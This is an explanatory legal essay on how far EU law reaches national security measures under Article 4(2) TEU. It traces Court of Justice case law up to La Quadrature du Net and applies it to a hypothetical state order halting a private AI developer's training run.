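# National security under Article 4(2) TEU and the power of an EU member state to halt a private AI developer

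## What does Article 4(2) TEU say, and how does security fit into EU law?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), part of the EU's founding law, leaves national security to the member states. For example, a government might cite national security to order a private AI company that does only civilian work to stop a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model) for 90 days. Does EU law still apply to that order?

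If EU law applies, the company can rely in court on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and on the EU's internal-market rules, which protect the freedom to trade goods, provide services, set up business and move capital. The government then has to justify its action. Otherwise, the company has only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg.

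### The text and where it came from

The EU rests on two treaties of equal legal value. The TEU contains its aims, values and institutions, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012) (TFEU) contains most of the working rules. Article 4(2) TEU requires the Union to respect the equality of the member states, their national identities and their "essential State functions", including territorial integrity, law and order, and the safeguarding of national security. It then adds: "In particular, national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State."

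The sentence on national security was the last part to be added. In 2004 the governments agreed a Constitution for Europe, which already included the duty to respect essential state functions. French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Two years later the governments put most of its content into what became the Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009. The Council of the European Union's *IGC 2007 Mandate* (2007), which set the instructions for the intergovernmental conference that drafted Lisbon, added the national security clause to the end of the 2004 wording. The mandate doesn't explain the addition, but its other changes suggest that the governments were wary of extending the Union's powers. They inserted the word "only" into the rule that the Union acts within the powers it has received. They also created what is now Article 73 TFEU, under which member states may organise cooperation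 between their national security departments "under their responsibility".

The Lisbon Treaty also gave the Charter of Fundamental Rights the same legal force as the treaties, as Rojszczak (2021) points out in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*. So the treaty that strengthened states' claim to run their own security also strengthened individuals' claims against their states.

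Rojszczak, a legal scholar at Warsaw University of Technology, describes the clause as an explicit grant of exclusive competence over national security. However, exclusive competence does not in itself mean immunity from EU law. Elsewhere, the treaties make exclusions explicit. Under Article 45(4) TFEU, the rules on free movement of workers "shall not apply" to employment in the public service, and Article 51 uses the same words for activities connected with official authority. Article 4(2) TEU has no such wording. A government can answer that "sole responsibility" would be a strange phrase for a power that EU courts may review, and that the sentence added in 2007 must do more than repeat the duty of respect that precedes it. The wording alone therefore does not settle whether the clause exempts national security from EU law.

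### Powers, primacy and the courts

Under the principle of conferral, in Articles 4(1) and 5 TEU, the EU may act only where the member states have given it a competence in the treaties, and they keep all other competences. The opening articles of the TFEU list the EU's competences. For example, the EU alone is competent for trade policy towards the rest of the world, it shares competence with the member states over the internal market, energy and transport, and it may only support what they do in fields such as industry and education. National security is not on any of the lists.

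So the EU could not pass a law that reorganises French counter-intelligence, but a French security measure might still conflict with EU law. Member states also keep their power over direct taxation, yet the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has long held that they must use it consistently with the treaties. For example, a state sets its own corporate tax rate, but it may not tax a company more heavily because the company comes from another member state. The main dispute is whether national security works the same way.

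Under the principle of primacy, an EU rule prevails over a conflicting national rule, and the national court must set the national rule aside. The Court of Justice developed this principle in its judgments from 1964 onwards, and no article in the treaties now in force states it. The failed Constitution had such an article, but in the 2007 mandate the governments replaced it with a declaration, which recalls that under settled case law the treaties and EU legislation "have primacy over the law of Member States". Primacy helps a company only if an EU rule applies to its case.

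Disputes of this kind reach the Court of Justice by two main routes. One is the preliminary reference under Article 267 TFEU, in which a national court pauses a case to ask the Court of Justice what an EU rule means. Any national court may ask, and a court of last instance generally must. The Court of Justice answers the question, and the national court then decides the dispute in line with that answer, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. An AI company would have to use this route, because it can sue its government in the national courts but not before the Court of Justice.

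The other route is the infringement action, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, takes a member state to court under Article 258 TFEU. The Commission must first let the government respond and then issue a reasoned opinion with a deadline. It may sue only if the state does not comply in time. Another member state can also bring an action under Article 259, though governments rarely do. A state that loses must end the breach. If it does not, the Commission can go back to the Court, which may impose a lump sum or a running penalty under Article 260.

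In many cases, an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, publishes an Opinion proposing a legal solution before the judges rule. The judges often adopt the proposal, but it does not bind them, so an Opinion is good evidence of how the law may develop but weaker evidence of what the law is.

### Scope and derogation

A security measure either falls outside the scope of EU law, so that EU law does not apply to it, or falls within that scope and restricts something EU law protects, but for a reason EU law permits. The second case is called a derogation, and a government that relies on one must justify it before a court.

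Suppose a government sends soldiers to guard its power stations. No EU rule governs where a state posts its troops. A citizen who objects can go to the national courts and argue from the national constitution, and can eventually complain to Strasbourg. If a national judge asked Luxembourg about the deployment, the Court of Justice would have no EU rule to interpret and would decline to answer. It could not ask whether half the soldiers would have been enough. (Posting troops is the easy case. The hiring of soldiers and their working hours have come before the Court several times, with less tidy results.)

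In 2022 Elisa Eesti, a telecommunications provider in Estonia, applied for permission to use hardware and software from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its mobile networks. The Estonian authorities considered Huawei "high-risk" and its equipment a danger to national security. The dispute went to the Administrative Court in Tallinn, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for a preliminary ruling. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta delivered her Opinion in March 2026, which the Court summarises in a press release, *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026). In her view, member states may in principle exclude such equipment, but a court must be able to review the decision, including its proportionality. She considers a "general suspicion" of the manufacturer insufficient and says the authorities must assess how the operator intends to use the particular equipment and the risks of that use.

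In the Estonian case, the national judge therefore has to ask questions that never arise under EU law for the soldiers. The judge must ask whether the decision restricts a right under EU law, whether EU law allows an exception on this ground, and whether the authorities examined the actual risk. The judge must then assess proportionality, which requires that the measure be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not put an excessive burden on the company. The government may win on every point, but it has to provide reasons and evidence.

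Whether a measure falls within the scope of EU law also determines what the person affected is entitled to know. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes how Hungary handles foreigners whom its security agencies consider a threat. The agencies' opinion binds the immigration authority, but the file is secret, so neither the authority nor the foreigner learns the reason. Judges may read the file, but the foreigner cannot answer undisclosed allegations. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a rights group that has litigated against this system for years, so this is a participant's account. The legal point still holds, because EU law regulates much of immigration and Hungary must therefore justify these limits by EU standards. The Court had already ruled in *ZZ* (2013), a case on the free movement of EU citizens, that a state may restrict the right to an effective remedy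 only as far as strictly necessary, and that the person must at least learn the essence of the grounds. Nobody could have relied on that ruling if the expulsions had been outside the scope of EU law.

Both positions can also appear in a single piece of legislation. Rojszczak gives the example of the e-Privacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Under Article 1(3), the directive does not apply "in any case" to activities concerning state security. Under Article 15(1), a member state may restrict the directive's rights where this is "necessary, appropriate and proportionate" for certain aims, including national security. If the exclusion covered every measure with a security purpose, there would be nothing left for the national security exception to permit. The Court used this argument in 2016 to reject a broad reading of the exclusion. The argument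 is sound for the directive, but how far it applies to Article 4(2) TEU is less clear, because the directive came into force seven years before Lisbon and its drafters could not have had the national security clause in mind.

A measure can still be subject to EU law even if a particular directive does not cover it. In September 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi gave an Opinion on a Lithuanian law that allows bidders to be excluded from public contracts on national security grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics* (2026), Biondi thinks that the EU's procurement legislation does not govern those grounds, but that the authorities must still assess each case individually, respect proportionality, give reasons and give the bidder access to a court. He starts from the principle that member states alone are responsible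 for assessing their security needs and choosing their measures, but that the measures must respect EU law when they concern a field it governs. On that view, "sole responsibility" means that member states make the decision, without settling which rules it must meet.

### The other security clauses in the treaties

Several other treaty articles deal with security. Most are derogations, each from one particular freedom. The other two are Article 346 TFEU, which protects a state's secrets and its arms industry, and Article 347 TFEU, which covers war and comparable emergencies.

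| Provision | Function |
|---|---|
| Article 4(2) TEU | The Union must respect essential state functions; national security remains each state's sole responsibility |
| Article 36 TFEU | A state may restrict imports, exports and goods in transit on grounds that include public security |
| Article 45(3) TFEU | A state may limit the free movement of workers on grounds of public policy, public security or public health |
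| Article 52 TFEU | A state may treat foreign nationals who set up business differently on the same three grounds; Article 62 extends this to services |
| Article 65 TFEU | A state may restrict movements of capital and payments on grounds of public policy or public security |
| Article 72 TFEU | EU rules on borders, asylum, and police and judicial cooperation do not affect states' responsibility for law and order and internal security |
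| Article 346 TFEU | A state may withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and may protect those interests in the arms trade |
| Article 347 TFEU | States must consult each other when one of them takes emergency measures, for example in war, that could disturb the internal market |

The market derogations come with conditions. Under Articles 36 and 65, for instance, a restriction must not be a means of arbitrary discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade or capital movements. Article 72 is worded more broadly, but it qualifies only the part of the TFEU that contains it, so a state cannot rely on it to justify restricting a company's freedom to provide services.

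These derogations suggest that Article 4(2) TEU does not stop the internal-market rules from applying whenever security is at stake. If the governments had intended that, they would probably not have kept so many security exceptions in those rules when they rewrote the treaties in 2007. The argument is incomplete, though, because the market articles concern "public security" rather than the "national security" named in the 2007 sentence.

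### National security and public security

The treaties define neither national security nor public security. The Court treats public security as the wider term, covering both the internal and the external security of a state, and has applied it to matters as different as fuel supplies and organised drug dealing. National security is the core of public security, and in 2020 the Court tied it to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. EU legislators also distinguish the two, listing national security, defence and public security separately in Article 15(1) of the e-Privacy Directive.

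In the law on telephone and internet records, the level of threat determines how far a state may go. Mollenkamp (2023), in *National Security, Privacy, and Possible Alterations*, a working paper by a Stanford law student, finds three levels in the Court's 2020 case law. The highest is a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, followed by serious threats to public security and then ordinary crime. Only at the highest level may a state make providers store everybody's traffic and location data as a precaution. Mollenkamp objects that national security has no substantive definition, so governments can invoke the term to get around EU privacy rules. This is slightly overstated, since the Court's 2020 wording provides a loose definition, but a government still gains a good deal by having its problem classed as a national security threat.

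A threat to national security is also a threat to public security, so a state that restricts trade to protect itself, for example by banning a supplier, can rely on the ordinary public security derogations. It needs Article 4(2) TEU only if it wants to keep the measure entirely outside EU law and beyond review by the judges who apply it.

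## How did the Court treat security claims before 2020?

Since the 1980s, governments have argued before the Court of Justice that EU law does not apply to their security measures. The Court usually disagreed, but in 2003 it held that EU law did not apply to German conscription. In 2006 it held that the EU's data protection directive did not cover airlines' transfer of passenger data to the American authorities, even though the airlines were private companies. The Court therefore had precedents on both sides when it returned to the question in October 2020.

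(Until 2009 the Court called most of this law "Community law", after the European Community, which the Union absorbed under the Lisbon Treaty. The difference matters only for the 2006 case.)

### A general exception for security?

Marguerite Johnston was a full-time reserve officer in the Royal Ulster Constabulary, then Northern Ireland's police force, which did not let women carry firearms. In 1980 the chief constable stopped renewing women's contracts in the full-time reserve but kept offering them to men. Johnston challenged this before an industrial tribunal under a 1976 directive on the equal treatment of men and women at work. Before the hearing, the British government issued a certificate stating that the refusal to renew her contract served national security, public safety and public order. The Earl of Arran, a minister, later told the House of Lords that the certificate had stopped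 the tribunal from considering the merits (Hansard, 1987).

The tribunal referred the case to Luxembourg, where the United Kingdom argued that the Treaty's security clauses together showed that EU law did not apply to this field. In *Johnston v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1986) the Court drew the opposite conclusion from the same clauses. Each clause covers a specific case, so the Treaty contains no "general proviso" for every measure a state takes for public safety. The Court reasoned that such a proviso might impair the binding nature and uniform application of EU law. The certificate failed too, because the directive gave anyone who alleged discrimination a right to go to court. Advocate General Marco Darmon had proposed this result in the *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1986), arguing that the demands of public order may alter the scope of judicial review but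 cannot remove the right to it.

The chief constable could still have won, because the Court accepted that a state facing frequent assassinations might reserve general policing duties for armed men, as long as national courts could check the decision and it was proportionate. The Court rejected only the argument that women needed special protection, since the danger was the same for any armed officer. The British government then withdrew the certificate procedure for cases on employment and training but kept the national security exemption, which tribunals could now review. The Court did not decide whether the Treaty's emergency clause, now Article 347 TFEU, could have covered the measure.

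*Johnston* has a weakness as a precedent today because the Treaty in force in 1986 contained no equivalent of Article 4(2) TEU. After 2009, a government could argue that the general clause the Court had failed to find now existed. The Court dealt with this briefly in *ZZ* (2013), holding that a decision does not escape EU law merely because it concerns state security. In support, it cited a 2009 ruling against Italy on customs duties for imported equipment with civil and military uses, but it had decided that case under the older treaties. It did not explain what, if anything, Article 4(2) had changed.

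### Soldiers and conscripts

The cases on women in the armed forces tested the Johnston ruling on one of a state's core decisions, who fights for it. *Sisters in Arms* (Trybus, 2003) describes two arguments that governments used. The simple one was that defence policy lay outside the Community's powers. The more sophisticated one was that women reduced combat effectiveness and national security therefore justified a derogation.

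Angela Sirdar had been in the British Army since 1983 and cooked for a commando regiment of the Royal Artillery. When she and more than 500 other chefs lost their jobs to defence cuts, the Royal Marines, who were short of chefs, offered her a transfer. They withdrew the offer when they realised she was a woman. Their "interoperability" rule required every Marine, including cooks, to be able to fight in a commando unit, and they held that the presence of women was incompatible with this.

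In *Sirdar* (1999), France, Portugal and the United Kingdom argued that decisions about the organisation of the armed forces fell outside the Treaty, especially when they were meant to ensure combat effectiveness. The Court agreed that member states organise their own armed forces, but held that this does not place such decisions entirely outside EU law. It repeated its reasoning from *Johnston* and extended it from internal to external security.

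The United Kingdom also wanted a lighter form of review, with courts asking only whether the authorities could reasonably have thought the policy necessary. The Court set a stricter standard. A judge must ask whether the measure really has the purpose of guaranteeing public security, and whether it is appropriate and necessary for that purpose, while leaving the authorities "a certain degree of discretion". But the Court readily accepted the Marines' policy because they were a small force meant to attack first, their chefs did serve as front-line commandos, and they made no exceptions at recruitment. It did not ask for evidence that women would have made the unit less effective.

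Eleven weeks later, Germany lost *Tanja Kreil v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2000). Kreil, who had trained in electronics, had applied to maintain weapon electronics in the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, but German law admitted women only to the medical and military-music services. The government argued that defence remained within the member states' sovereignty. The Court gave the same answer on scope as in the British case, and then found the ban disproportionate. The ban covered almost every military post, so the demands of particular jobs could not justify it. Women in the medical and music services also received basic weapons training, which made it hard to argue that the use of arms was itself the reason for excluding women. Germany amended its constitution later that year to let women volunteer for armed service.

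Alexander Dory then relied on the Kreil ruling to challenge conscription. He argued that if women could serve under arms, there was no objective reason to conscript only men, and that military service delayed men's entry into work and training. The German government replied that conscription kept the army in contact with society and made wartime mobilisation possible. In *Alexander Dory v Federal Republic of Germany* (2003) the Court repeated that military measures are not exempt from EU law as a class. But it held that EU law does not govern a state's choices of military organisation for the defence of its territory or its essential interests, and that conscription was such a choice. The delay to men's careers was an inevitable consequence of that choice and did not bring it within EU law. The Court considered that a contrary ruling would encroach on national powers by forcing Germany to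 conscript women or abolish conscription.

Pechstein, in *Der Fall Alexander Dory*, a commentary for German law students, treats the ruling as a question of justification, decided under the public security exception. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning, which held EU law "not applicable" to the choice and never asked whether conscripting only men was necessary, as a derogation would have required. The better explanation is probably that the directive regulated employers, and the army acts as an employer when it recruits volunteers, whereas a conscript does not enter the labour market to get the post. Even so, rules on volunteers and rules on conscription both determine who serves, and the Court said little about where a choice of military organisation ends. A government can at least take from Dory that a security measure does not come under EU law simply because it has economic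 side effects.

### Who must prove that an exception is necessary

In two later cases, states wanted to depart from EU rules that plainly applied to them. Austrian law required the federal authorities to order passports, driving licences and identity cards from Österreichische Staatsdruckerei without a public tender. The company had been the state printing office but was by then private, as the European Commission pointed out in *Commission refers Austria to Court of Justice*.

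Austria relied on the essential security interests clause in Article 346 TFEU and on similar exceptions in the procurement directives. As Sanchez-Graells reports in *AG Kokott Advocates Restrictive Interpretation of Security-Based Derogations of EU Procurement Law*, it argued that it had to keep the production process secret, guarantee that documents were authentic and secure their supply. None of these concerns is fanciful, since a forger who learned how a passport is made could do real damage. But Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2017), in *Commission v Austria*, read the exceptions strictly, and the Court followed her in March 2018, as Sanchez-Graells notes in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control?*

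The Court accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests, but required a state relying on an exception to show that it needs it. Austria therefore had to show that a competitive tender could not have protected the same interests. It failed to do so, because the authorities could have held a tender and still given all production to one supplier, bound the bidders to secrecy and subjected the winner to security checks. Under the ruling, a state could still rely on an exception if it could explain why no less restrictive arrangement would work.

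The refugee relocation case raised the same issue in a more political setting. In 2015 the EU set up a temporary scheme to move asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Poland and Hungary relocated nobody, and the Czech Republic took twelve people and then stopped. The DCU Brexit Institute, a research centre at Dublin City University, records the three states' defences. Poland and Hungary argued that the law-and-order clause in Article 72 TFEU, read together with Article 4(2) TEU, allowed them to refuse the scheme because of a general threat to public security. The Czech Republic argued that the scheme did not work.

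In *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020), the Court ruled against all three states. It treated Article 72 as an exception that a state must justify. According to a summary by the Irish legal rights group FLAC, the states had wide discretion to decide whether an applicant was dangerous, but they had to investigate case by case and rely on objective and specific evidence. None of them had done so. The scheme already allowed a state to refuse an individual who posed a danger, which made a blanket refusal even harder to defend.

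Both rulings place the burden of proof on the government, but they are weaker evidence on the scope of EU law. The Court did not have to decide in either case whether EU law covered a purely national security measure, because the procurement directives covered printing contracts and the relocation decisions bound the three states by name or by their terms.

### When private companies hold the data

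After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying to or from its territory to give its customs authorities access to passengers' reservation records. European airlines that complied risked breaking EU data protection law, but refusing could bring American penalties. In 2004 the Commission therefore declared that the American authorities would protect the data adequately, and the Council approved an agreement with the United States. The European Parliament, which considered the protection too weak, asked the Court to annul both decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor intervened in support of Parliament.

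The dispute in *Joined Cases C-317/04 and C-318/04* (2006) depended on Article 3(2) of the 1995 data protection directive. Under that article, as the Court quoted it, the directive did not apply to data processing in the course of an activity outside Community law, "and in any case to processing operations concerning public security", defence or state security. The Commission, supported by the United Kingdom as intervener, argued that the exclusion covered only what public authorities did. The airlines, which are private businesses, collected the data and arranged its transfer.

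The European Court of Justice (2006) rejected this argument and annulled both decisions. It accepted that airlines first collect the data to sell tickets, which is a commercial activity under EU law. But it treated the transfer as a separate operation that was not necessary for the airlines' service. Public authorities had set up the transfer for public security and law enforcement, so it fell within the exclusion even though private companies carried it out.

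Parliament won the case but did not get the protection it wanted, because the Court did not rule on its privacy arguments. The judgment also gave governments their best precedent. If a company's handling of data can fall outside an EU directive because the state wants the data for security, a state could argue the same about other duties it imposes on companies.

The 2006 judgment is a narrow precedent, because the Court was interpreting an exclusion in one directive and did not set a general limit to EU law. A subject "outside Community law" could still fall under other Union rules and was not necessarily for the member states alone. At the time, the Union handled police and criminal justice cooperation under a separate set of rules, part of what Mendez, in *Passenger Name Record Agreement*, calls the EU's "Byzantine pillar structure". The EU used those rules to negotiate a replacement agreement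 with the United States within months.

Three years later, in 2009, the Court upheld the legal basis of a 2006 directive that required telephone companies to store data on everyone's calls and messages, though not the content, for between six months and two years. Ireland had argued that the legal basis was wrong because the directive's aim was to fight crime, not to improve the internal market. The Court held that the directive regulated what service providers did in the internal market and did not govern what the police did with the data. It distinguished the passenger-data case because the transfers there belonged to a framework that public authorities had created for public security.

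In April 2014 the Court struck down the 2006 directive for interfering too deeply with privacy, and within a week the Swedish operator Tele2 stopped storing the data. The Swedish regulator ordered it to start again under national law. Tom Watson, a British member of parliament, and others challenged a 2014 Act that let a minister order operators to keep such data for up to a year. The Czech government argued that a law whose sole aim was to fight crime fell outside the e-Privacy Directive. The British government accepted that EU law covered storing the data but denied that it covered the authorities' access to it.

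In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others* (2016) the Court conceded that fighting crime and protecting security are activities of the state. It still held that the directive covered both storage and access, because a law on storage requires the provider to process data and a law on access requires the provider to hand it over. The Court ruled that member states may not require general and indiscriminate storage to fight crime, though they may require targeted storage to fight serious crime.

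This ruling left the question of national security open. The questions put to the Court and its answers centred on crime, although the British Act also allowed storage for national security purposes. The Court also did not mention the passenger-data judgment. A government could therefore still argue that EU law covered a duty to help the police but not a duty to help the intelligence services.

### Purpose or actor

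By 2020 governments and their opponents were relying on two different tests. Under a purpose test, a measure falls outside the scope of EU law if the state adopts it to protect national security, whoever has to carry it out. The passenger-data judgment and the phrase "sole responsibility" in Article 4(2) TEU support this test. Under an actor test, the outcome depends on whether the measure regulates what private parties do or the state acts by itself. The 2009 ruling on Ireland's challenge and the Tele2 judgment support that approach.

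Neither test accounts for all the earlier cases. The Court applied EU law to the Royal Marines' recruitment policy, which both tests would have exempted. The policy served combat effectiveness, which satisfies a test based only on purpose, and the Marines are part of the state, which satisfies one based only on the actor. For the 90-day order to the AI company, the purpose test would grant an exemption because the government's aim is national security, but the actor test would not, because the company does the training.

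## What did La Quadrature du Net and Privacy International decide?

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice chose the actor test, at least for telecommunications, in two judgments, *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* and *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others*. Both came from the Grand Chamber, the fifteen-judge formation that hears the Court's most important cases. The Court held that EU law applies when a state makes phone and internet companies store their customers' data or hand it over, even if national security is the only purpose. When intelligence agencies collect the data without involving the companies, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights limit them.

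The Court rejected the governments' argument that the surveillance laws at issue fell outside EU law, but it accepted for the first time that a serious threat to national security can justify storing everyone's data for a limited period.

### The British, French and Belgian laws

The British case concerned section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. That section let a minister direct a telecommunications company "to do, or not to do, a particular thing" if the minister thought this necessary for national security or for relations with a foreign government. The minister had to consult the company first and believe that the direction was proportionate. The company had to obey even if the direction conflicted with its other duties under telecommunications law. The minister could forbid the company to tell anyone about the direction, and could keep it from Parliament if disclosure would harm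 national security.

Ministers used this power to make network operators give the intelligence agencies bulk communications data. The data showed who had contacted whom, when, from where and by what means, but not what they said. The public learned of the practice in 2015, partly from a parliamentary committee's report. Privacy International, a campaign group, challenged it before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies. In 2016 the tribunal held that the practice had breached the European Convention on Human Rights while it was secret, but had complied since the government acknowledged it in November 2015. The tribunal then asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law applied to the practice.

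In its questions, the tribunal told the Court it had found that bulk data was essential because it let the agencies discover previously unknown threats, and that the safeguards from the 2016 Tele2 judgment would frustrate this work and put the country at risk. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) infers from the wording of the questions that the referring courts were hoping for a different answer. That is a fair description of the British tribunal but fits the French court less well, at least on scope. Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona records in *AG Opinion 15 Jan 2020* (2020) that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, assumed that EU law applied.

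An order to stop an AI training run would have the same form as a section 94 direction. A minister, acting under a statute, would give one named company a binding instruction "not to do" something, on grounds of national security. The directions before the Court instead required operators to deliver data, and nobody asked it about a prohibition, but what it said about Article 4(2) TEU does not depend on that difference.

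The French cases concerned a duty on phone companies, internet providers and hosts of online content to keep connection data for a year. For telephone calls, the Advocate General's Opinion lists the date, time and duration of each call, the equipment, the recipient and the location. For internet services, the data appeared to include IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection), passwords and payment details. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and several non-profit internet providers challenged the rules. They also challenged decrees under which the intelligence services could collect data in real time and have operators run algorithms on their networks to detect terrorist activity. In Belgium, a bar association and human rights groups asked the Constitutional Court to annul a 2016 law with a similar twelve-month duty.

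France and Belgium used stored data for ordinary criminal investigations as well as counter-terrorism. The British case was a clearer test of Article 4(2) because only the intelligence agencies received the data.

### The governments' case for exclusion

Nine governments argued in the British case that the e-Privacy Directive did not apply: those of the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, France, Cyprus, Hungary, Poland and Sweden. They said the work of the intelligence agencies is an essential state function and, under Article 4(2) TEU, the sole responsibility of each member state. In their view, the directive reflects that division of powers because its Article 1(3) excludes activities concerning state security "in any case". If security measures still had to satisfy the directive, the exclusion would have no practical effect and the Treaty clause would have little effect.

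In the governments' view, it made no difference that companies carried out the operation. The Court had applied a similar exclusion to the airlines' transfers in its 2006 passenger-data judgment, and the governments saw no reason to read the one in the e-Privacy Directive differently. Their position also has a practical argument in its favour, because much of the information an intelligence service needs exists only on private networks. An exemption limited to what officials do with their own equipment therefore leaves out a large part of modern security work.

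The Tele2 judgment conflicted with the governments' position. Ireland argued that only the 2006 judgment was compatible with Article 4(2), which implied that Tele2 was wrong. France proposed instead that Tele2 apply to measures against crime and the 2006 judgment to state security and defence.

France's version of the argument was better because it did not ask the Court to abandon a ruling less than four years old. Campos Sánchez-Bordona replied that Tele2 had expressly mentioned the fight against terrorism, so its reasoning extended to any other threat to national security. This does not fully answer France's argument, because terrorism is a crime as well as a security threat, and the Court had dealt with it in Tele2 as a particularly serious form of crime.

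### Why the directive covered the companies

The Court started with the exclusion in Article 1(3), which lists activities such as defence and state security. It described these as "activities of the State or of State authorities", unrelated to fields in which individuals are active. EU Law Analysis (2020) notes that the Court had already used this wording in earlier cases to read the exclusion narrowly.

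The Court then looked at what the directive regulates. Under Article 3, the directive applies to the processing of personal data in connection with public communications services, so it regulates the companies that provide them. A company that stores data or transmits it to an agency is processing data, even if the state ordered it to, so the directive still applies.

Finally, the Court repeated its 2016 argument that the national security exception in Article 15(1) would be pointless if the directive did not cover such measures. In his Opinion, Campos Sánchez-Bordona also reasoned that if passing a law counted as an "activity of the State", a government could disable the directive's safeguards just by citing national security, a term with no precise meaning. He therefore confined the exclusion to the "material actions" of public authorities, as opposed to their legislative or regulatory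 functions.

That contrast would not help a government argue that an order to a single company is exempt because it is neither a law nor a regulation. Each direction under section 94 was also an individual instruction, and the Court looked at the statute that allowed ministers to give it and at what the operators had to do as a result. The Advocate General's test does not depend on the type of legal act either. The exclusion covers what public authorities undertake themselves, "without requiring the cooperation of private individuals" and without imposing obligations on them in running their businesses.

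The Conseil d'État had given examples of surveillance measures that require nothing from operators. Two articles of the French Internal Security Code let the intelligence services use tracking devices and equipment that picks up signals from nearby phones. The Court accepted that the e-Privacy Directive does not protect the people concerned when member states act directly in this way, without imposing processing obligations on providers. Those people must rely on the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, and on a separate EU directive if the police are processing the data to fight crime.

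An intelligence officer who wants to follow a suspect's car can attach a tracker to it or order the phone company to report where the suspect's phone is. The aim is the same and the information may be almost identical, but only the order to the phone company falls under the e-Privacy Directive.

### The passenger-data judgment

To reach this result, the Court had to explain why the 2006 passenger-data judgment did not apply. One of the Advocate General's two explanations was that the 2006 case arose from cooperation with the United States, so its international and governmental side outweighed its commercial side, whereas the data-retention laws were purely domestic. The Court did not adopt this explanation.

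The Court adopted the other explanation, which depends on a difference in wording. The 1995 directive excluded "processing operations" concerning public security, defence and state security. Anyone can process data, so that exclusion covered companies as well as ministries. The e-Privacy Directive instead excludes "activities" concerning the same subjects, which the Court took to mean activities that only a state can carry out. The Court added that its reading was consistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018. The GDPR excludes processing that competent authorities themselves carry out to fight crime or protect public security, and separately allows states to restrict rights for national security.

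The textual distinction is weaker than it looks. The formula about "activities of the State or of State authorities" comes from *Lindqvist*, a 2003 judgment on the exclusion in the 1995 directive. In 2006 the Court quoted that formula and still held that the airlines' transfers fell outside the directive. If the same formula applied to both directives, the change from "processing operations" to "activities" can hardly explain the opposite results. More likely, the Court had changed its view of companies that act on a state's orders and preferred not to say so.

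Governments can no longer rely much on the 2006 judgment, because the Court limited it to the wording of a repealed directive.

### What the Court said about Article 4(2) itself

Most of this reasoning concerns the text of one directive on electronic communications. That directive does not regulate the training of AI models, so an AI company that received a 90-day stop order could not rely on its Article 3 or Article 15(1). Other EU legislation may have a differently worded exclusion, which would have to be interpreted separately.

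The Court dealt separately with the Treaty. It acknowledged that member states define their essential security interests and choose the measures to protect them. But the mere fact that a state has taken a measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" or release the state from its duty to comply. That statement covers EU law in general, and the Court supported it with *ZZ*, the Austrian passport-printing case and the refugee relocation case, none of which concerned telecommunications. This part of the judgments does carry over to AI. A government cannot take the stop order outside the scope of EU law simply by showing that it issued the order to protect national security.

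The sentence establishes that a security purpose is not enough to take a measure outside EU law, but it does not identify what brings a measure within EU law in the first place. In the 2020 cases, the measures fell within EU law because the e-Privacy Directive covered them. The AI company would have to find another EU rule that covers the order, most obviously one of the internal-market rules.

The Court described the exception for direct state action as a limit of the e-Privacy Directive, so it is only an inference that Article 4(2) draws the same line throughout EU law. The Opinion gives this some support because it links the exclusion to member states' competence over national security where they exercise it "directly, using their own resources". European Law Blog goes further and reads the Treaty clause as excluding national security from EU law, though only narrowly, to cover the activities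 of intelligence agencies. Both readings give the same result for a tracking device, but they would differ if the EU tried to regulate the agencies' own work. The Treaty would prevent that on the blog's reading, while the Court's text leaves the question open.

### How the Court defined national security

Since the storage duties fell within EU law, the Court had to decide what a threat to national security could justify. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it examined this aim under the e-Privacy Directive for the first time and gave the definition that later cases rely on. It said that the responsibility for national security in Article 4(2) corresponds to the primary interest in protecting "the essential functions of the State and the ...". This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially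 those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself.

Terrorism is the Court's only example, but the definition depends on how serious the effects could be and what they would damage. It does not require a foreign enemy or an intention to do harm. Economic structures are covered, but a government would have to show a danger of serious destabilisation, which is much more than a loss of competitiveness. The Court also distinguished threats to national security from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, "even of a serious nature", that affect public security.

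The Court used the definition at the stage of justification, to decide how far a state may go, and not to determine which measures fall outside EU law. It held that national security ranks above the other aims in Article 15(1), including the fight against serious crime, and can therefore justify more serious interferences with fundamental rights. A government that proves a threat to national security has a stronger defence, but it still has to present it to a judge.

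The Court set several conditions for an order to store everyone's data. There must be sufficiently solid grounds for believing that the state faces a serious threat to national security, and the threat must be shown to be "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary. The state may renew it if the threat continues, but each order needs a foreseeable end, and storage must not become systematic. A court or an independent authority with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the state is observing the safeguards.

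The words "or foreseeable" let governments act before an attack is under way. The Court did not say how likely the danger must be or how far ahead a state may look. But it required grounds for the assessment, so a government cannot rely on the mere possibility of harm.

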